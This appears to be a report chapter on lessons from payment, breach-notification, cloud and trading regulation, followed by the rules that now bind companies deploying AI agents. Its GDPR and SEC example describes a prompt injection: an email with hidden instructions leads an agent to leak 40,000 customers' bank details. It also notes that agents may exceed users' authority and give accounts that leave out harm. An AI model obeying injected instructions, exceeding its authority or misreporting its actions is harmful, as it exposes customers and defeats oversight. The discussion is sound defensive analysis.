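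Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell by more than three-quarters within about three years at merchants that had installed chip terminals. Visa had an interest in presenting its policy as a success, and merchants with the worst fraud had the strongest reason to upgrade. In the Federal Reserve's broader figures on card payments, in-person fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online and by phone, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Total card fraud increased by about $0.4 billion.

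A chip doesn't protect purchases made by typing a card number into a website, so some thieves probably moved online. Some of the extra remote fraud would have happened anyway because online shopping was growing quickly. The chip still worked against the fraud it was designed to stop. A company that starts making its accounts-payable agent hold payments to changed bank accounts should expect a similar shift, with fraudsters trying invoices from invented suppliers instead.

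### Breach-notification laws

Until 2003, no US state had a general law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. California changed this after intruders broke into a state computer centre in April 2002. The centre held payroll data on about 265,000 state employees, including some legislators, who learned of the theft weeks later. The legislature passed the law that September, and it took effect in July 2003. Kingdon had listed policymakers' personal experience as one way an issue reaches the agenda, although Birkland's stricter definition excludes it.

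In February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint revealed that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had bought personal records from it. It first notified about 35,000 Californians, as their state's law required. After officials elsewhere asked about their own residents, the company notified more than 100,000 people in other states. ChoicePoint later paid $15 million to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Soon after the disclosure, other states began passing their own notification laws, and the last two, Alabama and South Dakota, did so in 2018.

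California's law followed a fairly obscure incident. Without the law, few people might have heard of the later ChoicePoint case, which in turn helped spread the rule.

Data breach disclosure laws could reduce identity theft by prompting victims to watch their accounts, or by making companies protect data better to avoid embarrassment. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2008) tested the overall effect using identity thefts reported to the FTC in each state. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in reports after a state adopted a law with the change over the same period in states without one. If reports rose by 8% in states that had just adopted a law and by 10% in those without one, the difference would suggest that the law cut the growth in reports by about two percentage points. The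 researchers also adjusted for income, urbanisation, the strictness of each law and trade between states.

Researchers first estimated that data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft by an average of just 2% between 2002 and 2007, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes them as finding "no statistically significant effect". The journal version, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011), added two years of data and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

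The 6.1% reduction applies only to identity thefts caused by breaches. The same study reports that breaches caused up to 35% of the identity thefts whose cause was known. If that share held for all identity theft, the reduction would be about 2% of the total. Identity theft cost companies and consumers $56 billion in 2005, so a 2% reduction might save around $1.2 billion a year if losses fell in proportion to cases.

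The estimate could be too low because a national company that improved its security in response to California's law would have protected people in every state, shrinking the measured difference between states with and without laws. Notified victims may also be more likely to report a theft, so reports could rise even if thefts fell. The estimate could be too high if states that passed a law early were also taking other measures against fraud.

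*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the effectiveness of breach notification laws as far from settled. A study by Aniket Kesari, whose abstract Public Citizen published, criticises earlier work for treating these laws as if they all did the same thing. Some require companies to notify regulators as well as consumers, some let individuals sue, and they differ on how serious a breach must be before companies have to report it.

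The effect on companies' reputations may also be weaker than lawmakers hoped. D'Arcy and Basoglu (2022), in *The Influences of Public and Institutional Pressure on Firms’ Cybersecurity Disclosures*, cite a review of 41 studies that found announcing a breach usually caused a small, brief fall in the share price. A security leader therefore can't assume that fear of bad publicity will persuade a board to spend more.

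D'Arcy and Basoglu's research suggests that companies respond more to their own breaches than to other companies'. They examined prompt filings to US investors by listed companies that had breaches between 2005 and 2018, and used Google searches to measure public attention. Greater attention after a company's own breach led it to disclose more about its security, especially if the attacker came from outside. Companies made fewer disclosures after breaches at others in their industry, unless they had also suffered an outside attack. This suggests that many companies prefer not to draw attention to a risk when a competitor is in trouble, though it doesn't necessarily mean they spend less on security.

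### Cloud computing, where contracts came first

Companies that rent computing power over the internet put their data on machines they don't own and usually can't inspect. Amazon began selling such services widely in 2006. Early customers worried about who else could reach their data, where it was stored and what would happen if the provider failed.

Security checks for cloud services came from customers' demands rather than from a single accident or law. Large customers, especially banks and governments, sent providers long lists of security questions before signing contracts. Answering each list separately was expensive, so providers hired independent auditors to examine their controls and gave every customer the same report. Many also sought certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. In 2011, the Cloud Security Alliance opened a public register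 of providers' security answers. That year, the US government also created FedRAMP, a programme that lets one federal agency reuse another's security assessment of a cloud service. Congress wrote FedRAMP into law only in December 2022, after agencies had used it for about a decade.

Contracts also divided responsibility for security. The provider protects the buildings, the machines and the underlying software, while the customer decides who can open its files and how to set up its systems. This leaves a gap when customers misunderstand their part. In 2014, an attacker got into the cloud account of Code Spaces, a small company that stored software for other developers, and deleted most of its data and backups. The company closed, but no new rule followed. As at PocketOS, anyone with a single credential could delete both the live data and the copies.

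Existing law covered some of the larger failures. In 2019, an intruder used a misconfigured firewall to take data on about 106 million people from Capital One's cloud systems. The next year, a US banking regulator used its ordinary powers over banks to fine Capital One $80 million, partly for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud.

Companies kept moving to the cloud. The share of EU businesses with at least ten employees that bought cloud services rose from 19% in 2014 to 45% in 2023, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Audits probably made cautious buyers more willing to use cloud services. It is harder to tell whether audits also reduced breaches, because well-run providers are more likely to seek certification.

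This history is an imperfect guide because agents differ from cloud services. An auditor who confirms that a cloud provider encrypts its disks can expect that to stay true for months, but an agent can behave differently when its model or instructions change, so its certificate may soon be out of date. Cloud customers also had bargaining power because they could keep using their own machines. A company has less power to demand better terms if its employees are already using agents without approval.

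### What early and late movers paid

Automated trading offers the clearest comparison between the cost of an incident and the cost of regulation. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office, gives the SEC's cost estimate for the market access rule. The 1,375 affected brokers would together pay about $114 million initially and $113 million a year afterwards, or roughly $83,000 and $82,000 for the average broker. Knight lost more in 45 minutes than the rule was estimated to cost the whole industry over four years.

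These figures don't prove that every broker should have acted sooner. They are estimates made before the rule took effect, and a firm of Knight's size would have needed to spend far more than the average. Most brokers with weak controls also never had a loss like Knight's. To justify spending $83,000 a year by the prevention of a $460 million loss alone, a firm would have to reduce the yearly chance of that loss by about 0.018 percentage points, or one in 5,500. That threshold is low for a firm that trades billions of dollars a day, but a small broker could never lose $460 million and would have to do the calculation with its own figures.

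Target's experience with chip cards shows how moving early can waste money. It issued them in the early 2000s but dropped them after about three years, because few other companies had adopted them and they brought little benefit on their own. A decade later, Target paid for chips again, as well as for its data breach, which had cost $292 million by early 2017. Insurance covered about $90 million of that. Keeping the earlier programme might not have saved Target much of this money. Chips would have made the stolen data less useful for counterfeiting cards, but they wouldn't have kept the malicious software off its tills.

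Some merchants that bought chip terminals to prepare for October 2015 also paid more than they expected. They couldn't switch the terminals on until the payment companies certified them, and they bore the cost of counterfeit fraud while they waited.

The benefit of moving early therefore depends on whether a control works without anyone else's cooperation. Knight could have had a second technician check its servers whatever other brokers did. Likewise, a company can limit what its agent may pay without waiting for competitors. But a shared system for proving an agent's identity to suppliers is useful only once the suppliers adopt it.

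No comparable figures exist for breach-notification laws or the cloud. The evidence on whether early security spending generally works better comes mainly from hospital studies, which the next section covers.

### Does regulation come only after a spectacle?

Gary Phipps, an executive at the security vendor Helmet Security, argues in SC Media's *Don’t wait for NIST* that regulation "arrives when spectacle forces action," not when standards bodies finish their work. He warns that one avoidable failure by an agent could lead to regulation of the whole industry. He therefore urges companies to secure their agents now, which would also benefit his employer.

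The dates don't support the claim in that form.

| Rule | First proposed, announced or passed | Event usually linked to it | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | January 2010 | Flash crash, May 2010 | July to November 2011 |
| Card liability shift | August 2011 | Target breach, late 2013 | October 2015 |
| California's notification law | September 2002 | ChoicePoint, February 2005 | July 2003 |

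The market access rule, the first notification law and the card networks' chip deadline were all public before the events people now associate with them. But smaller incidents had preceded each one, so none came from expert deliberation alone. The better-known events seem to have sped up the market access rule and helped spread notification laws to other states. The Target breach brought chip cards forward at one retailer but didn't change the networks' deadline.

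Phipps is closer to the truth about the pauses in share trading, which the SEC approved about five weeks after the flash crash. Regulators can act that quickly when they already have the authority and the fix is simple. Companies had much longer to prepare for the rules in the table, from about nine months in California to four years for chip cards. A security leader who reads regulators' proposals and business partners' new contract terms will usually have more warning than one who waits for an accident to make the news. The section on current requirements covers the rules that already apply to agents.

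These histories also make incidents seem more likely to change rules than they are. People remember the flash crash and ChoicePoint partly because rules followed, and few remember Code Spaces. Suppose 100 serious incidents occur and five of them lead to new rules. A history that covers only those five would suggest that serious incidents always lead to new rules, when only 5% did. The term "focusing event" encourages the same error, since people often apply it only after seeing what the event changed.

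The choice of cases also biases estimates of the costs. Knight is famous because its weak controls led to an enormous loss, while any broker whose equally weak controls did no harm went unrecorded. The same happens with agents. Knight's history is good evidence of how neglected software can exceed its limits, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely that is.

A fairer test would start with every incident of one kind, including the forgotten ones, and follow each forward. The SEC's list of trading errors is a small example. It includes the brief collapse of Google's share price in 2008, the loss at Southwest Securities and a 35% fall in the shares of the chip designer Rambus in January 2010. All were public at the time. None led to a rule by itself, but the SEC cited all of them when it explained why it wanted one.

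## Do security measures work better when adopted before outside pressure?

Most of the evidence comes from American hospitals. Researchers can compare hospitals that bought security products early with those that bought them late, using public lists of patient data breaches and an industry database of the security products hospitals use.

Proactive investment is security spending an organisation makes before it has had a breach, and reactive investment is spending it makes because of one. A law can push an organisation to spend before its first breach, so proactive spending isn't always voluntary. So whether early spending works better is a separate question from whether voluntary spending does.

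### What the best-known hospital study found

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied both questions using data on 2,386 US healthcare organisations. They called an investment proactive if the organisation made it before a breach and reactive if it came afterwards. The investment data cover 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*.

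Kwon and Johnson used a hazard model, a statistical method for studying when events happen. At each point in time, it compares the organisations that have a breach with all those that could have had one, and estimates how much a given characteristic raises or lowers the breach rate. The estimate is a hazard ratio, where 1 means no difference and 0.5 means half the breach rate.

The main analysis counts security controls, so a spam filter counts as much as a system for detecting intruders. An appendix instead weights each control by cost, using typical vendor prices and each organisation's size. Over three years, for example, intrusion detection cost $354.50 per user and encryption cost $24. The costs are estimates, not figures from the hospitals' accounts, but the two methods gave consistent results.

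The table applies the appendix's ratios to an invented group in which 20 of every 1,000 organisations would otherwise have a breach in a year.

| Change | Hazard ratio | Breaches per 1,000, instead of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of proactive investment, no legal pressure | 0.960 | 19.2 |
| One more unit of reactive investment, no legal pressure | 0.998 (not significant) | About 20 |
| One more unit of proactive investment, under legal pressure | 0.960 × 1.032 = 0.991 | 19.8 |
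| Legal pressure itself (first model) | 0.172 | 3.4 |

Each extra unit of proactive investment was associated with a 4% lower breach rate. These reductions compound, so ten extra units would be associated with a rate about a third lower. The appendix doesn't give the dollar value of a unit, so a security leader can't convert the 4% into a return on spending.

For reactive investment, the estimated reduction was 0.2%, too small to distinguish from zero, though reactive spending may still help. The standard errors in the appendix imply a 95% range of about 0.93 to 0.99 for proactive investment and 0.96 to 1.03 for reactive investment. The ranges overlap, so the true effects could be similar.

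Legal pressure weakened the link between proactive investment and fewer breaches, with each unit of investment associated with a reduction of about 1% instead of 4%. One explanation in the Temple summary is that an organisation trying to satisfy a mandate may not analyse its own threats. The effect of legal pressure is less certain than the 4% reduction, because the estimate behind the 1.032 is less than twice its standard error.

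Legal pressure was itself associated with roughly 80% fewer breaches, so the earlier results don't show that regulation was useless or harmful. The law variable's ratio is 0.172 in the first model and 0.212 in the second. Those ratios apply at the zero point of the investment scale. The advantage shrinks as investment rises, and in the second model it would disappear after about 48 units of proactive investment. Laws may therefore have done most for organisations that would otherwise have spent little.

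An 80% reduction is also too large to take at face value. Breach-notification laws had a far smaller measured effect on identity theft, and organisations under legal pressure may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Breaches also cause spending

Companies buy security after an attack, which can make security look harmful. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar ones that had not. In 2018, before the attacks, the two groups had products in about the same number of security categories, with averages of 1.87 out of 12 for the attacked group and 2.01 for the other. By 2022 the averages were 4.31 and 3.59. Someone who saw only the 2022 figures might wrongly conclude that having more security led to attacks. Woods and Böhme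 warn about spurious results of this kind in *SoK*.

Kwon and Johnson avoid the worst of this problem by separating purchases made before a breach from those made after one. But reactive spending can occur only at organisations that have already had a breach, and those may be larger, worse run or more attractive to thieves, and so likely to have another breach whatever they buy. Kwon and Johnson adjust for size and several other traits, and correct statistically for organisations choosing when to invest. No correction can fully account for something the data don't record, such as a capable security manager who buys early and prevents breaches.

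Such differences seem to matter. The first model in the appendix includes a separate variable for being proactive, and its ratio of 0.056 means a breach rate 94% lower. The timing of purchases alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues took another approach to the problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, using an official survey of Israeli businesses from 2020 and 2021. A plain comparison linked more controls to more attacks. The researchers then looked at 993 firms that knew of government security guidance issued in June 2017. They reasoned that firms that had fully implemented the guidance had probably adopted more controls before the year the survey asked about. When they used this difference to estimate the effect of controls, they found that more controls led to fewer attacks. For large firms with the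 greatest exposure, adopting six basic measures, such as two-factor login and regular updates, cut the estimated chance of having to handle an attack from 80% to 42%.

That estimate depends on a small difference between the groups. Firms that had fully implemented the guidance used 15.8 of the 20 controls on average, against 14.7 for the rest, and 42% of them had handled an attack, against 49%. If those firms were also more careful in ways the survey didn't cover, some of the benefit attributed to the controls came from that care instead. Still, the result counts against the idea that security measures fail when the government prompts them, although these firms could choose whether to follow the guidance.

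### Security for show

A hospital can install a security product without changing how anyone works. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, call this symbolic adoption, and contrast it with substantive adoption, in which the hospital builds security into its daily routines. Coffey Health System, a small Kansas hospital, may have skipped even a required security analysis. It settled allegations that it had falsely claimed to have done the analysis in 2012 and 2013, according to Eddy's *Kansas hospital pays $250K to settle charges it falsified EHR security risk assessment*.

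Angst and colleagues studied more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. No database records which hospitals adopt security for show, so the researchers used a statistical model to sort hospitals by how their breach risk changed over time into two groups, which they labelled symbolic and substantive. Older, smaller or for-profit hospitals were more likely to fall into the symbolic group. In that group, having more security products was associated with a breach risk that rose over the years. In the substantive group, the risk rose at first and then stayed roughly level. Having more products was not associated with fewer breaches in either group.

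The labels "symbolic" and "substantive" are interpretations. The model classifies a hospital as symbolic partly because its breaches increased, so concluding that symbolic adoption leads to more breaches is somewhat circular. An old hospital might also have more breaches because its computers are old. Angst and colleagues attribute the early rise in breaches in the substantive group to the time hospitals need to absorb new technology, but record-keeping may explain part of it. Their data contain nine breaches in 2005, when the public list began, and 202 in 2006, though they report similar results without the 2005 data.

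The two hospital studies even differ on how many hospitals had a breach from 2005 to 2010. Kwon and Johnson identified 234, and Angst and colleagues identified 515. One likely reason is that Angst and colleagues counted every hospital in a group when the group had a breach. They also compared investment in one year with breaches in later years, and concluded that investing early helped only the substantive adopters.

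Official certification had mixed effects. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied hospitals that attested to meeting the first stage of federal "meaningful use" standards for electronic health records, which include protecting patient data. They matched these hospitals with similar ones and compared changes in breaches. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by insiders rose at first and later fell, perhaps because staff were getting used to new systems. Attestation had no visible link to malicious breaches by insiders. A hospital that looked only at the early results would have expected further gains against outsiders and missed the later drop in accidents.

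### The case for learning from attacks

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) prove in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that reacting to attacks can work almost as well as planning ahead. In their model, a defender divides a fixed budget among the possible routes into a company's systems. The more the defender spends on a route, the more an attacker must pay to use it. The attacker sees the allocation, picks a route and collects a reward. The defender then learns which route the attacker used, and the cycle repeats.

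The reactive defender begins without knowing any of the attack routes. After each attack, it shifts some of its budget to the route the attacker used and leaves the rest on routes used in earlier attacks. For example, a security team might divide 100 hours a month between email and a supplier website because attackers have used both. If the next few attacks come by email, the team moves a few hours from the website to email after each one, but still spends some time on the website.

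The proof compares this learning defender with the best plan that someone with complete knowledge of the system could have fixed in advance. As attacks accumulate, the attacker's average profit against the learning defender approaches, or falls below, the average profit against that plan. With 100 possible routes, the attacker's average extra profit per attack is at most about 21% of the defence budget after 100 attacks, and less than 2% after 10,000.

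A learning defender can also beat a realistic planner, who must guess what attackers want. Suppose ten systems look equally tempting, but only one holds anything worth stealing. A planner who spreads the budget evenly spends 90% of it on the other nine, while a learning defender finds out which systems attackers target.

The result holds only if the company can survive each attack, move its budget freely and see the attacks that occur. Barth and colleagues accept that a reactive approach suits catastrophic attacks badly, because the company may not get another chance to use what it learned. Seeing attacks can also be difficult for a reactive company. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* describes a simulation in which companies that invest only after incidents remain unable to see their risks. Monitoring has to be in place before an attack to reveal it, so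 even a reactive company needs some proactive investment.

In 2013, Johnson replied to this line of argument, without naming Barth and colleagues, in Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* He argued that such reasoning overlooks what organisations learn by looking for their own weaknesses, and cited his hospital study with Kwon as evidence that proactive spending works better.

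The reply doesn't refute the proof, but the hospital results may still be consistent with it. The proof's guarantee becomes strong only after many attacks, and if 234 of the 2,386 organisations had a breach, about nine in ten had none of their own to learn from. Hospitals that spent after a breach may also have overreacted to it, which Barth and colleagues warn against. They advise CISOs to consider all past attacks but give more weight to recent ones.

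### Early controls without early deployment

None of these studies covers AI agents, and the hospital studies mostly count older tools such as firewalls and antivirus software. The 4% reduction is therefore not a valid input to a calculation for the accounts-payable agent.

The hospital results also don't support buying or deploying agents early, because Kwon and Johnson compared when organisations bought protection, not when they began keeping electronic records. A company invests proactively in security if it sets up payment limits and logs months before its first agent goes live, but not if it deploys an agent immediately without either. The section on experimenting early or waiting covers when to deploy, which is a separate decision.

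The company can learn from experience which controls it needs only where it can survive the losses. In the invented example, the finance department can adjust its checks after each routine fraud, but the company may not survive the $5 million loss. A daily payment limit of $100,000, combined with a daily check of what the agent has paid, would keep that loss small enough for the company to survive and learn from. The limit has to be in place before the agent starts making payments, but the company can adjust many of its other checks later.

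Learning from real attacks may still be slow. At 20 malicious invoices a year, the company would need five years to see 100. It can learn faster by testing the agent with simulated attacks, though real fraudsters may use different ones.

The proof measures success by an attacker's profit, so it doesn't cover accidents. Most of the recorded real-world harm from agents involved no attacker. A company can still learn from its agents' mistakes, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply in those cases.

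Companies can also adopt agent controls for show. An auditor sees the same approval screen whether clerks read it or click through it. The security leader can test this by occasionally inserting a payment that has the wrong bank details and can't leave the company, then counting how often the clerks reject it.

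## What do regulators already require of companies that use agents?

Few laws mention AI agents, but many existing rules apply to companies that use them. A company that leaks personal data has the same legal duties whether an employee or an agent sent the file. The EU has a broad AI law, but the law firm Steptoe finds that it has no separate set of rules for agents, which are covered by several overlapping laws instead. The rules differ in who must follow them.

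| Kind of rule | Examples | What it means for a company that uses agents |
|---|---|---|
| General law | Data protection, securities law, financial rules | Binding now, whatever software the company uses |
| AI law for deployers, the companies that use AI systems | EU AI Act | A few duties now; the main duties for high-risk uses start in December 2027 |
| AI law for developers | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | No duties for most companies, but some useful disclosures |
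| Voluntary guidance | US work on agent standards | No duties, though customers and regulators may come to expect compliance |

### One leak, several deadlines

Suppose a brokerage listed in the United States has customers in the EU and lets an agent read customer records to answer emails. A fraudster sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent replies with a file containing the names and bank details of 40,000 customers, 8,000 of them in the EU. Staff discover the reply at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

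The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, sets the shortest fixed deadline. A company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A fraudster having bank details plainly puts people at risk, so the notice is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The company can report what it knows and add details later. If the risk to customers is high, it must also tell them without undue delay. If a vendor runs the agent for the company, the vendor must report a breach to the company, which must still notify the authority.

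The SEC's 2023 rule requires listed companies to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. If the brokerage decides on Wednesday, it must file by the following Tuesday, describing the incident and its likely effect on the business. A leak of 40,000 records may not be material to a very large company, which then wouldn't have to disclose it under this rule.

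An agent's own mistake can also count as a cyber incident. The SEC explained in the release accompanying the rule that an accidental exposure of customer data can qualify even without an attacker. The rule covers systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so moving the agent to a vendor's servers doesn't remove the duty.

| Rule | Who must be told | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
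| GDPR | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| GDPR | People at high risk | Without undue delay | As soon as the company knows who they are |
| SEC disclosure rule | Investors | Four business days after deciding the incident is material | Tuesday of the second week |
| SEC's Regulation S-P, for brokers and some other financial firms | Customers whose sensitive data leaked | 30 days after becoming aware | Wednesday of the fifth week |
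| Rules of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator | FINRA, if the firm concludes that it seriously broke securities rules | 30 days after that conclusion | Depends on the investigation |
| EU AI Act | Nobody, because answering customers' emails isn't a high-risk use | None | None |

Companies outside finance have similar deadlines under US state breach-notification laws. California and New York, for example, generally give companies 30 days to notify residents.

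The company can meet these deadlines only if it can find out what the agent did. It needs logs that show which records the agent opened and where it sent them, and the agent must not be able to change those logs. The agent's own account isn't enough, because it may leave out the harm. Without good logs, the brokerage might have to warn every customer whose record the agent could have reached.

The GDPR also applies before any data leaks. A company may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and must protect that data in proportion to the risk. A company may therefore break the law as soon as it deploys an email agent that needs delivery addresses but can also read everyone's bank details. Fines for poor security or a missed notification can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and fines for breaking the law's basic principles can reach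 twice that.

### FINRA's position on agents

FINRA first discussed the risks of agents in its 2026 annual oversight report, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). It published a longer set of observations on 27 January 2026, which Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) summarises. FINRA wrote no special rules for agents. It holds that its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so a brokerage is as responsible for what an agent does as for anything else in its business.

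The January observations describe agents that act without meaningful human validation or exceed the user's authority. They also warn that an agent's many steps can be hard to reconstruct afterwards, Mondaq reports. Each is a problem under FINRA's long-standing rule that firms must supervise their business. After the leak, an examiner could ask who approved the agent's access to bank details, who reviewed its emails, and which steps led to the reply. A brokerage that cannot answer may have broken the supervision rule even if it met every notification deadline.

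In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA encourages firms to talk to it as their plans for agents develop. A brokerage that does so can learn whether FINRA dislikes a proposed use before spending money on the agent.

Other financial regulators are moving in the same direction. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans to adapt its framework to supervise AI-enabled financial systems, CIO Dive reports. In July 2026, Singapore's central bank and a group of financial firms published a white paper, which is an industry framework and not a regulation, on keeping agents within safe limits while they work, according to Family Wealth Report (2026).

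### Which uses the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act doesn't define agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. The Act can also bind a company outside the EU if what its system produces affects people in the EU.

Most of a deployer's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex I of the Act lists product laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices. AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of such a product, or is itself the product, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. Annex III lists uses in eight areas:

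- biometrics, such as recognising faces
- critical infrastructure, such as electricity and road traffic
- education, including admissions and marking
- employment, including hiring, promotion, dismissal and monitoring workers
- essential services, including credit checks on individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

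This list includes an agent that ranks job applicants, even if it never handles money, but not the accounts-payable agent, which could lose $5 million in a night. "High-risk" in the Act refers to risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company can't use the Act's categories in place of its own estimate of losses.

A high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person must approve each decision. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as one of the duties for high-risk systems, not as an exemption from those duties. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, such as sorting documents. But the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that an Annex III system that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

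General-purpose agents are harder to classify because one product can both book travel and rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on how the provider, the Act's term for the company that supplies a system, describes the agent. An agent marketed as suitable for almost any task counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent screening applicants.

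If a vendor clearly rules out using an agent for hiring and a company uses it to rank applicants anyway, the company has changed the system's purpose and can take on the provider's duties. Those duties are much heavier than a deployer's and include technical documentation and a formal assessment before use. A recruiter could put the company in this position without telling anyone, so a list of approved agents should also record what each may be used for.

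The draft guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### What deployers of high-risk systems must do, and when

European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text of the deployer's duties. The table applies them to an agent that ranks job applicants.

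| Duty | For the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Use it only for the kinds of decision the instructions cover |
| Assign competent people to oversee it | Give a recruiter the training, time and authority to overrule it |
| Check any input data the company controls | Make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Monitor it, and suspend it if it presents a risk | Stop using it, and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay |
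| Report serious incidents | Tell the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities |
| Keep its logs | Store those under the company's control for at least six months, subject to data protection law |
| Inform people | Tell applicants that the company is using it, and tell employees and their representatives before using it on staff |

Some deployers, including lenders that check individuals' credit, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using a system. A deployer that breaks its Article 26 duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

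These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Many compliance guides written before July are therefore out of date.

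The regulation also keeps an exemption for high-risk systems already in use before the new date. A system loses the exemption if its design changes significantly after that date, and systems used by public authorities are not exempt. A company that deploys a hiring agent in November 2027 to qualify may not keep the exemption for long, because developers replace models often, and a new model that changes how the agent ranks people could count as a significant change.

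Some parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, including most use of AI to infer employees' emotions at work. Companies must also take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, although the July amendment removed any suggestion that they must guarantee a particular level. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design public-facing agents so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. AAIF, an industry group for agent software, says the notice must appear at the start of the first interaction. A company that builds its own customer-service agent is usually the provider, so it has to add the notice itself.

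### What deployers gain from laws on developers

Three US state laws mainly bind the large companies that develop the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million but allows only 72 hours for a report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

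A company that only uses an agent has no duties under these laws and will learn little from them about ordinary losses. SB 53 covers catastrophes, such as an incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold 200 times the $5 million fraud in the accounts-payable example. Incident reports go to the state, not to customers, and California's public summaries will be anonymous. A customer that wants to hear about a fault in its model within days needs a contract clause requiring that notice.

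The published documents can still help a company choose a supplier. When a developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. A security leader can ask a vendor which developer's model it uses, then compare the uses and restrictions in the report with the agent's proposed job. From 2028, a customer can also ask the developer what its auditor found.

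Other state rules do apply to companies that deploy AI, mostly when it helps make important decisions about people. Illinois employers have had to tell workers about certain uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026. California's privacy regulations add duties from January 2027 for businesses that rely on automated technology for decisions such as hiring and lending.

### NIST's work on agent standards

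The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. The initiative covers industry standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agent identity and authorisation by 2 April, and planned meetings with industry from April. It promised research and guidelines but gave no date for a finished standard.

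If an agent logs in with an employee's password, no one can tell from the log whether the employee or the agent made a payment. NIST's identity project may demonstrate how a company could use existing standards to give each agent its own identity and permissions, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Pillsbury also notes that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often influence regulators' expectations and customers' purchasing requirements. Customers' demands shaped cloud security in much the same way.

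A company can give each agent a separate account now, because almost any standard will require it. It has less reason to pay a vendor for "NIST-compliant" agent security yet, because NIST has not published a standard for it. Guidance from six government agencies, discussed in the section on how much authority agents should have, already covers the permissions an agent should have.

### When a government order removes the model

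A company can comply with every rule and still lose its agent because a government acts against the developer. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the order disrupted customers everywhere, came after the model's release and didn't follow any agreed test of what makes a model too dangerous.

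Switching to another developer wouldn't have removed the risk. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This restriction delayed access to a new product, which is much less disruptive than losing one a company already relies on.

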